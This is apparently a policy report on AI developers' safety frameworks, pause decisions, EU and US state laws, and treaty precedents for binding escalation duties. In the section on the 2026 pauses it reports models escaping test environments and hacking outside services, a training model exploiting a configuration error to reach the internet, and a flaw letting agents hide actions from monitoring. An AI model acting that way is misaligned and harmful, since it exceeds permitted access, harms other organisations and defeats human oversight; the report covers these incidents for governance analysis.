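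This clause resembles Anthropic's old exception more than its new scenarios, because the safeguards apply until OpenAI has evidence that a rival has behaved badly. Its main weakness is that it compares OpenAI's safeguards with the rival's. If the rival had almost none, OpenAI could satisfy this condition with fairly weak ones.

Both companies' clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk other models already pose. Suppose four companies sell models that give a novice the same help with a biological weapon. If one company withdrew its model, the novice could still use the other three. Each company can therefore correctly claim that its model adds almost nothing to the danger, even though the four models together create all of it.

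Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this reasoning. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how that comparison affected its conclusion. It must also publish the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make the reasoning more visible but do not require Anthropic to stop.

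### A two-party example

An example shows why a pause that everyone wants may still fail. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop training for a year while they improve their safeguards. The scores below are invented. Higher scores are better, and A's score comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

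Both developers would rather pause together and get 3 each than race and get 1 each. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If neither can see or trust the other, they both continue and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

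The result changes if each can see what the other is doing. Suppose both agree to pause, B secretly continues, and A finds out after six months and restarts. B then scores 4 for half the year and 1 for the other half, an average of 2.5. Keeping the agreement would have given B a 3, so B loses by cheating, even without a penalty. B would gain only if A took more than eight months to notice.

A penalty makes up for slower detection. If the cheating country also loses 1 point, perhaps because other countries stop supplying it with chips, discovery after nine months leaves it with 2.25 points, and honesty is again the better choice.

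Even then, each side needs some confidence that the other will pause. If A expects B to continue, A is better off continuing too, because it gets 1 from a race and an average of only 0.5 from pausing alone for six months. If a side that continues is discovered after six months and faces no penalty, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to pause. If the penalty applies to whichever side continues while the other pauses, that threshold falls to 25 percent.

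The example leaves out a third developer that never agreed to pause and could overtake both. It also assumes that racing is disappointing at worst. A developer that thought its own next model might cause a disaster could score continuing below zero, and would pause whatever its rival did.

### Whether states are in the same position

A government can make all the developers on its territory pause at once. If American law required every developer to pause at the same threshold, OpenAI would not fall behind Anthropic by obeying. Companies find it harder to arrange a joint pause themselves, partly because competition law restricts some agreements between rivals.

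The remaining competition would come from abroad. If the American lead over China is six or seven months, as both Finke and Scher et al. estimate, the American government could order a pause of several weeks and still keep most of that lead. A company that paused alone for that long might fall behind a domestic rival.

The two-party example also fits states better than companies, since the United States and China together hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments can use intelligence services to look for a secret training run and trade restrictions to punish a breach, while companies have few comparable tools.

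But a state may have more to lose than a company by pausing alone. A company risks its customers and investors, while a government might fear that a rival will gain a lasting military advantage. Suppose that pausing alone scores −4 in the example instead of 0. With discovery after six months and no penalty, each side would have to be more than 83 percent sure that the other would pause, up from 50 percent. Governments that see AI as a military contest therefore need much better evidence that their rivals will pause than governments that see it mainly as a business.

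The country that is behind may also value a joint pause less than the leader does, because the pause preserves the leader's advantage. The Global Times made a similar objection to Amodei's plan for a slowdown. China might therefore ask for something in return, such as access to chips or safety research.

A treaty could at least solve the problem of who goes first, because its duties can begin for all parties on the same day. Treaty law also generally allows a party to suspend its obligations if another party commits a serious breach, so the duty to pause would apply unless there was evidence of cheating. If negotiators instead copied Anthropic's scenarios, each government could keep developing AI until it was satisfied about the other's conduct, and the duty might never begin.

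### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped letting frontier models in its research clusters run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each project before letting it resume. Further pauses followed.

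| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet, July | Different for each project | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The incident and, by OpenAI's August account, the possible Critical finding on Astra |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, from 7 August | Much of it still on hold on 18 August | A tier, applied as a precaution |
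| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Both the incident and the tier |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | A second incident |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | Failure to meet OpenAI's safety standards before release |

OpenAI's explanations make it hard to separate the effect of the tier from that of the incident. On 18 August OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent. By 1 September it was describing the two-week halt as a step taken after the incident to strengthen its training systems. Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a tier. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*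 (Maundrill, 2026) also distinguishes them from the earlier measures. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the tier would have led to a pause of the same length if OpenAI's models had not just hacked another company.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September after a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The halt was unrelated to any safeguard tier. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

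OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra held back a product but did not necessarily stop research. In November the company cited the decision as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards, but it had already released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. A developer with several models can keep one off the market and still use the others to compete.

A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 31 August, however, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests.

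### Who decided to resume

OpenAI set the conditions for restarting its training and judged for itself whether it had met them. Under its framework, the company's leadership makes the final decisions on safeguards. OpenAI's November account does not specify how often the internal advisory group and the board committee review such decisions. A White House official told Axios that the US government knew of the plan to delay Astra because OpenAI had volunteered the information.

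Outsiders had some access, but they did not control the restart. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

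### How much the pauses prove about competition

The 2026 pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and OpenAI reported that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI still paused in August, when its closest rival was arguing that a slowdown was unnecessary, and again in September.

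But these pauses were short and mostly partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August while the largest run was on hold. The September halt lasted eleven days, about 5 percent of the seven-month lead that Finke attributes to American developers, so it could hardly have erased that lead. A company that had to invent a new kind of safeguard before it could resume might need to stop for much longer.

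OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop. A developer whose models hack other companies risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers' trust. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In terms of the example, continuing had become less attractive to OpenAI whatever its rivals did. A developer has less incentive of this kind to pause when a model reaches a biological-weapons tier, because the pause would mainly protect the public from a harm that has not yet occurred. The events of 2026 therefore support a duty to stop briefly after an incident more strongly than they support an open-ended duty to stop when a model reaches a tier.

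OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that had paused at the same time and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have lost three weeks without knowing it. States that agreed to pause together would therefore need to notify each other before restarting.

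## What happened when the EU and US states wrote the frameworks into law

In 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop training and when to start again. Legislators in the European Union and some American states have begun to limit developers' freedom to make such decisions by legally requiring safety frameworks. These laws bind companies, not governments, but they are the closest existing test of whether a developer's safeguard tiers can become duties.

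### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, agreed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

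The tiers appear in a Code of Practice of July 2025, which explains one way to comply with the Act, and not in the Act itself. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A developer that doesn't follow it must still demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the regulator can still find a signatory in breach.

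### The Code's steps, from framework to report

A signatory must first write a framework and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Within five business days of confirming the framework, the signatory must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework describes the signatory's tiers and the safeguards each would need. It must also include an estimate of when the signatory will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. Under a treaty, such an estimate could give other governments warning before the model existed.

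Developers define their own tiers, but each tier must be measurable and describe what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that there is always another tier to reach. Developers must use tiers for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in an online copy from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets out the later steps. The developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin to allow for improvements after the tests, abilities the tests missed, and safeguards that people might get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, so developers face the problem that led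 Anthropic to drop its own figure in 2024.

The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risk. Amazon, Cohere and xAI had no condition for halting development in their own frameworks, but they accepted one by signing the safety chapter. Each still decides what risk is acceptable.

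By the time the model goes on the market, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim report explains why the company thinks the risk is acceptable. The full report must include:

- the reasons for going ahead, the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
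- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months

The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasoning. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A regulator therefore sees much more than the public can learn from a system card, including evidence it can use to question the company's conclusion.

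The Code also gives outsiders access that the companies' own frameworks rarely promise. Unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. The developer normally cannot delay the evaluators from publishing their findings by more than 30 business days. But this access comes after release, so it is better suited to correcting a bad release decision than to preventing one.

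Serious incidents have the strictest deadlines. A developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, and ten days for a death. States might owe one another similar notice under a treaty, but here the developer notifies a regulator.

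The Code accounts for marginal risk in one place, by exempting a model from its security duties if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense where a thief could use the open model instead, but it also means that another developer can end a signatory's duty to protect its weights by publishing those of a more capable model.

### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties in other ways. Meta, NVIDIA and DeepSeek were not on the list. Seven of the twelve developers in METR's comparison have therefore accepted the safety chapter.

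Mistral's signing of the Code shows how a law can add to the Seoul commitments, which the company also signed. METR's undated list recorded no framework from Mistral, but if the company has a model with systemic risk, following the Code means writing a framework and sending it to a regulator.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

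The AI Office soon sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring of models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

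In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the companies it was questioning about safety. Both had to explain the incidents in which their models attacked other organisations during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. IT Home's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient. The AI Office had announced no finding or penalty by mid-October, and on 24 November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

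Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the Act's first enforcement test. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model before its release. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that present rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this, but one of its officials described its position more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

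On that interpretation, the law would apply to an unreleased model only after its containment had failed. The Code's condition on development might then have little legal force until the model escaped or went on sale. States that wanted a tier to stop training would have to specify that the duty covers unreleased models.

The regulator's resources are also limited. The AI Office employed about 125 people in October 2026. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 200 to carry out the Act, half of them in the AI safety unit. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the same experts had asked for.

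Access to foreign models is harder to fix with money. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Code lets companies remove information from their reports when national security law requires it. The United States could therefore restrict what European inspectors learn about an American model even if its developer wanted to cooperate.

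### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use.

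A company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. California therefore makes each version binding while it is in effect but leaves its content largely to the company, so a developer whose framework doesn't call for a pause can comply with the law without ever pausing.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill that developers must also confidentially send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This addresses part of the problem now in dispute in Europe, because California officials should learn about some dangers that arise before release. But the assessments are the company's own, and the law gives the state no power to test or block the model.

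The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For a developer just large enough for the main duties to apply, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act. Several violations would cost more, but a company that expected a delay to cost tens of millions of dollars might still save money by breaking a promise. Bad publicity and the threat of stricter laws may deter it more than the fine.

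Enforcement also depends on how clearly a company writes its framework, because a duty to follow the framework has little effect if a court cannot tell what the company promised. The watchdog complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, depended on whether a condition in one column of OpenAI's framework also applied to the next column.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

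The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger in that it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped this ban and followed California's approach, so New York also relies mainly on the frameworks that developers write.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for yearly audits. An auditor with access to internal records could check steps that outsiders cannot see, such as when OpenAI restarted each part of its work on Astra. But an audit against a company's own framework cannot show whether the framework is strict enough. A yearly audit would also usually come too late to affect a particular release decision, though a company that expects an audit has more reason to keep good records.

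### Which elements of a tier the laws fix

| Element | EU, through the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The developer sets it, but it must be measurable | The developer sets it |
| Test | The developer chooses it, but it must be state of the art | The developer describes its own method |
| Who decides | The developer, with responsibilities assigned inside the company | The developer |
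| Response | No going ahead while the risk is unacceptable; the developer chooses the safeguards | Whatever the framework promises |
| Deadline | Fixed for assessments, reports and incidents | Fixed for reports, incidents and explaining changes |
| Way back down | A new assessment that finds the risk acceptable | Left to the developer |

New York's law divides these elements much as California's does. The Illinois bill's audits add a check on the developer but do not replace the developer's judgement.

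The EU and California made deadlines their firmest requirements, probably because they could set them without deciding how dangerous a model is. A regulator can tell whether a report arrived within five days, but needs expert judgement to decide whether a safety margin is large enough.

The legislators themselves set one kind of threshold, the amount of training compute that brings a company or model under the law. That figure can become outdated. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They recommended that the Commission update the figure or consider measures of what models can do.

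California also set the size of the harm that developers must consider. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law does not specify what probability of such harm is too high, which companies had also left open.

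### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote second frameworks in response to these laws. Comparing these frameworks with the companies' voluntary policies gives some evidence of what happens when a promise becomes enforceable.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law and to serve as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It has three tiers for each of three dangers, with thresholds almost unchanged from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, Tier 2 uses the same test as the Preparedness Framework's High level, and for cyberattacks, Tier 3 closely matches the Critical level.

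The legal document, however, leaves out the Preparedness Framework's halt to development at the Critical level. In it, OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. The document allows development to continue when the risk is acceptable, and it does not assign particular safeguards to any tier.

The legal document also leaves gaps in areas the Code covers. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and gives no tiers for it, although the Code requires them. The AI Office is entitled to the full framework, which may contain more than the public summary. If the full framework lacks these tiers too, the AI Office's response would show whether it is willing to insist on them.

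The law led OpenAI to cover more kinds of risk in its legal document than in its voluntary policy, and to count smaller disasters as severe. But OpenAI's firmest promise about how it would respond stayed in the voluntary policy.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use the framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

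Anthropic has committed itself to more on cyberattacks in its legal framework, which is legally enforceable, than in its voluntary policy. The legal framework includes a tiered system for assessing whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The voluntary policy had no cyber threshold at the time and did not gain one in 2026.

In December, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. On 24 February, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. The law did not prevent this because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Even if the promise had been in the document required by law, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a justification.

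### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. Suppose one developer writes that it will stop training within 24 hours of reaching a threshold, and another writes that it will take appropriate measures. If both keep training for a week after reaching the threshold, with the same safeguards, the first has clearly broken its promise and could face a penalty in California, while the second can argue that its measures were appropriate.

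OpenAI's two documents fit this pattern, because the halt appears only in the voluntary one. But OpenAI says it keeps them separate because the Preparedness Framework uses different definitions of catastrophic risk and does not depend on the laws' compute thresholds. A company subject to several laws may also want a document that follows their terms, whether or not it fears being fined.

The silent-revision study found that companies were already loosening their promises before these laws took effect, so liability cannot be the only cause. Two pairs of documents are enough to suspect that legal force weakens promises, but not to show how large the effect is.

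Developers still face some legal risk over commitments they leave in voluntary policies, because SB 53 also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A company that said it was following its voluntary policy when it was not might break this rule, though it could still change the policy before departing from it.

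The EU's approach should reduce companies' incentive to promise little. The Code requires a framework to be state of the art, so the AI Office can object to a vague one even if the company follows it. A legislature could go further and require every framework to include certain responses, such as halting development when safeguards are inadequate. Companies could still add stricter promises, but they could not lower their legal risk by leaving out the required ones.

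Regulators also affect what companies are willing to admit. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of digital policy, said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If a regulator banned models just for having a label such as OpenAI's "Critical", developers would have a strong incentive to find that their models fell just below it. The Code avoids this because its test is whether the risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place.

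### What a treaty could take from these laws

The laws show that tiers are settled enough to put into legal form, which answers one objection to an escalation duty. Under the Code, major developers have accepted a sequence of tests, tiers, safeguards and decisions overseen by a regulator. The EU also shows that 27 countries can share rules and one supervisor for the most advanced models. Treaty negotiators could copy much of the reporting system, including the incident deadlines, the forecasts of when a model will reach a higher tier and the duty to explain what would make a safety argument fail.

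States negotiating a treaty would get less help from these laws in setting thresholds. A treaty that copied either law would require each state to make its developers write tiers and follow them. Two states could both comply while their companies set the tiers at very different levels, and neither could object to the other's tiers until they had agreed on what level was too dangerous.

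## Turning a company's duty into a state's duty

A developer that breaks European or Californian law answers to a regulator, while a state that broke a treaty on tiers would answer to the other parties. Negotiators would first have to agree on a tier and write it into the treaty or an annex. Each party would then pass a law binding the developers under its jurisdiction and give an authority the power to inspect and stop them. Each party would also have to apply the tier to models run by its own agencies and armed forces, and tell the other parties when a model reached it.

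Other treaties already use most of these steps. The hardest legal question is how far a state is responsible when a private company breaks the rules.

### What a state must do to "ensure" compliance

The fullest answer comes from the law on deep-sea mining. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it, and the International Seabed Authority controls the work. The Authority's council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a sponsoring state must do, and the Chamber answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The opinion is advisory and interprets one convention, but it draws on general rules about when states are responsible for private conduct.

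The convention gives states a "responsibility to ensure" that the companies they sponsor follow the mining rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence, not of result. The state must use its power over the company, "deploy adequate means" and do its utmost to make the convention's rules effective. The Chamber thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a company, but also unsatisfactory to let the state disregard the company's conduct.

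To do its utmost, a state must start by passing laws, taking administrative measures to enforce them, and keeping both up to date. A contract with the company is not enough, because other states could not rely on it and might never see it. By this standard, the United States could not meet a treaty duty with the voluntary White House Accord. California's law would be stronger evidence of diligence, but it gives officials no power to test or block a model.

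The Chamber also held that the standard "has to be more severe for the riskier activities". Looking for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it, so the state must take more care at each stage. A general duty of diligence therefore already becomes stricter as the danger grows, but with written tiers, governments would know in advance when they had to do more and what they had to do. The standard can also rise with new scientific knowledge, so a state might fail to meet it by leaving old rules in place.

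States have accepted a binding duty that applies even when the science is uncertain. The mining regulations require sponsoring states to take a precautionary approach. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a state may not postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. Companies use similar reasoning when they activate safeguards as a precaution under their frameworks, though the mining rule does not specify a safeguard.

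The tribunal later applied the duty of diligence to fishing. According to vLex's *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC*, a state must take necessary measures, including enforcement, to ensure that vessels flying its flag obey the laws of the coastal states concerned. Neither opinion covers AI, and a developer doesn't need a state to sponsor it before training a model. A treaty would have to expressly create the duty for AI. A state that required a licence for large training runs would gain some of the control that a sponsoring state has over a mining company.

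### When a company's breach becomes the state's

A state's liability under the seabed convention comes from its own failure, even when a company caused the damage. Applied to a treaty on tiers, the Chamber's reasoning would give these results:

| What happens | Has the state breached the treaty? |
|---|---|
| A developer deceives a regulator that has adequate powers and uses them properly | No |
| A developer skips a required safeguard, and the state has no binding law or does not enforce it | Yes, because the state has not done its own part |
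| A developer exercises government powers, or the government adopts its conduct as its own | Yes, if the conduct breaks the treaty, because the law treats it as the state's conduct |
| The state knows that a model has reached a tier but does not notify the other parties | Yes, and careful supervision of the developer is no defence |

The state itself has the duty to notify. The mining rules also place some duties directly on states, such as helping the Authority to control the work. A state that fails in one of these duties cannot claim the exemption from liability that protects a careful sponsor when its company causes damage.

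A state that breaches its duty does not always have to pay. Under the seabed convention, a claimant must prove that the state's failure caused the damage. This would be difficult in an AI case, because a government could argue that the developer would have deceived even a better inspector. Under general international law, a state can be in breach even if no damage has occurred. A treaty on tiers should follow that general rule, since its purpose is to make states act before anyone is hurt.

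The Chamber's approach can also leave some damage uncompensated, because a state that has done everything required does not have to cover what the company cannot pay. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such cases. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than a developer is worth, so states might require developers to pay into a similar fund as a condition of working above a certain tier.

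### The state's own models

A government has more control over its own models than over a company's, so a treaty could impose a duty of result for the government's models, including those its army runs. The seabed convention is a precedent for treating state and private developers equally, because its rules apply to mining by states and state enterprises as well as by private companies.

Governments will resist a binding duty most strongly for military systems. The main convention on ship safety exempts warships, and a treaty that copied the exemption would leave out some of the models that rivals fear most. Developers could also avoid the tiers by moving a project into a defence programme. Negotiators might let military laboratories withhold details of their work while still requiring them to apply the safeguards, but other states would then find it harder to confirm that the laboratories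 had complied.

### Biosafety levels moved towards risk assessment

Anthropic took the idea of AI Safety Levels from laboratory biosafety. The World Health Organization (WHO) has published a biosafety manual since 1983, and WHO (2021) describes it as the foundation for national policy instruments. The manual encouraged countries to write their own codes for handling dangerous organisms. The biosafety levels therefore spread through guidance and national rules, and states had no duty to one another to apply them. National authorities and the laboratories judged what each laboratory needed.

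WHO changed its approach in the fourth edition of its Laboratory Biosafety Manual, published in December 2020. Earlier editions sorted organisms into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels, and many readers assumed that an organism's risk group determined the level of laboratory it needed. But the danger also depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff. Growing a large quantity of a virus, for example, is riskier than examining an inactivated sample.

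WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* drops both the risk groups and the levels, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021). The manual presents the change as a development of the third edition's risk assessment framework, with safety measures matched to the actual risk case by case. Some of the stepped structure survives, as the manual's contents still separate core requirements from heightened control measures.

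Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it replaced fixed safeguard levels for future models with arguments about risk. The history of biosafety supports Anthropic's complaint that a fixed level can be a poor match for the danger. It is weaker evidence that states could rely on such arguments in a treaty, because WHO's biosafety manual did not require one government to accept another's judgement. The manual is also not binding, so its wide use doesn't show how well states would comply with a binding duty.

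### Ship safety made private rules binding

Shipping offers a closer precedent for making private standards compulsory. Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a ship must meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a society that its flag state recognises, as Ship Inspection's *What is the international law on standards of design, construction and maintenance* explains. It can instead meet equally safe national standards. States gave private rules legal force without copying every technical detail into the convention.

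A flag state can ask a classification society to judge a ship but cannot hand over its responsibility. In the United Kingdom, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) is ultimately responsible for the safety of British ships. The MCA's *MGN 670* notes that the government often authorises classification societies to give approvals but reserves some decisions for a minister, such as whether to exempt a ship from certain rules.

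The analogy with shipping breaks down because AI developers write the frameworks for their own models, whereas classification societies don't build the ships they assess. IACS's *Classification societies* (2022), a paper from the societies' international association, describes a society as independent and externally audited, with no commercial interest in designing, building, owning or operating ships. This is the societies' own account, and they depend on fees from the industry. A treaty modelled on SOLAS would therefore refer to the rules of an independent testing body rather than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework.

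States later took more control of the classification societies' private rules. In 2010 they adopted "goal-based standards" for oil tankers and bulk carriers, which require new ships to stay safe throughout a specified design life, according to the Isle of Man Ship Registry's *MSN 059*. The societies write the detailed rules, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, audits those rules against the goals. An AI treaty could similarly set an acceptable level of risk and let technical bodies decide which safeguards keep risk within it. Governments would still have to agree on that level, which companies and legislators have so far avoided specifying.

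Compliance with SOLAS, the ship safety treaty, varies with the flag state, and some governments have registered many foreign-owned ships and supervised them poorly. The treaty partly makes up for this by letting port officials inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. A country has no comparable chance to inspect a foreign AI model, because people there can use it over the internet and the developer may never bring the weights across the border.

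### Health alerts put duties on states

The International Health Regulations come closest to an escalation duty, because governments wrote them as duties for themselves. A state must assess a health event using a decision instrument set out in an annex. For most diseases, an official asks whether the event is serious, is unusual, might spread abroad, and might lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of the answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. When a state has too little information to decide, it should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

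WHO can follow up reports from other sources without waiting for a notice from the state, and can ask the state to verify them. The state must send an initial reply within 24 hours. If it then refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the danger is great enough.

WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. Since 19 September 2025 there has also been a higher level, a pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also be overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing both, and must require a rapid and coordinated international response. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing emergency level. Its purpose was similar to that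 of an AI alert threshold, so negotiators should expect some states to resist an early alert for AI too.

The Director-General consults the affected state, which has no veto. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General decides after hearing from an expert committee. The procedure can move quickly. In May 2026 the Director-General consulted the health ministers of the two countries concerned and declared an emergency before convening the committee, according to Rev's transcript, *World Health Assembly in Geneva*.

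The regulations are much weaker on the response, because the recommendations that follow an alert are not binding. A separate Pandemic Agreement would give the Director-General's decision legal effects for the states that join it. The existing regulations provide an outside decision-maker, notice and a procedure for ending an alert. A treaty on AI tiers would need a binding response as well as these.

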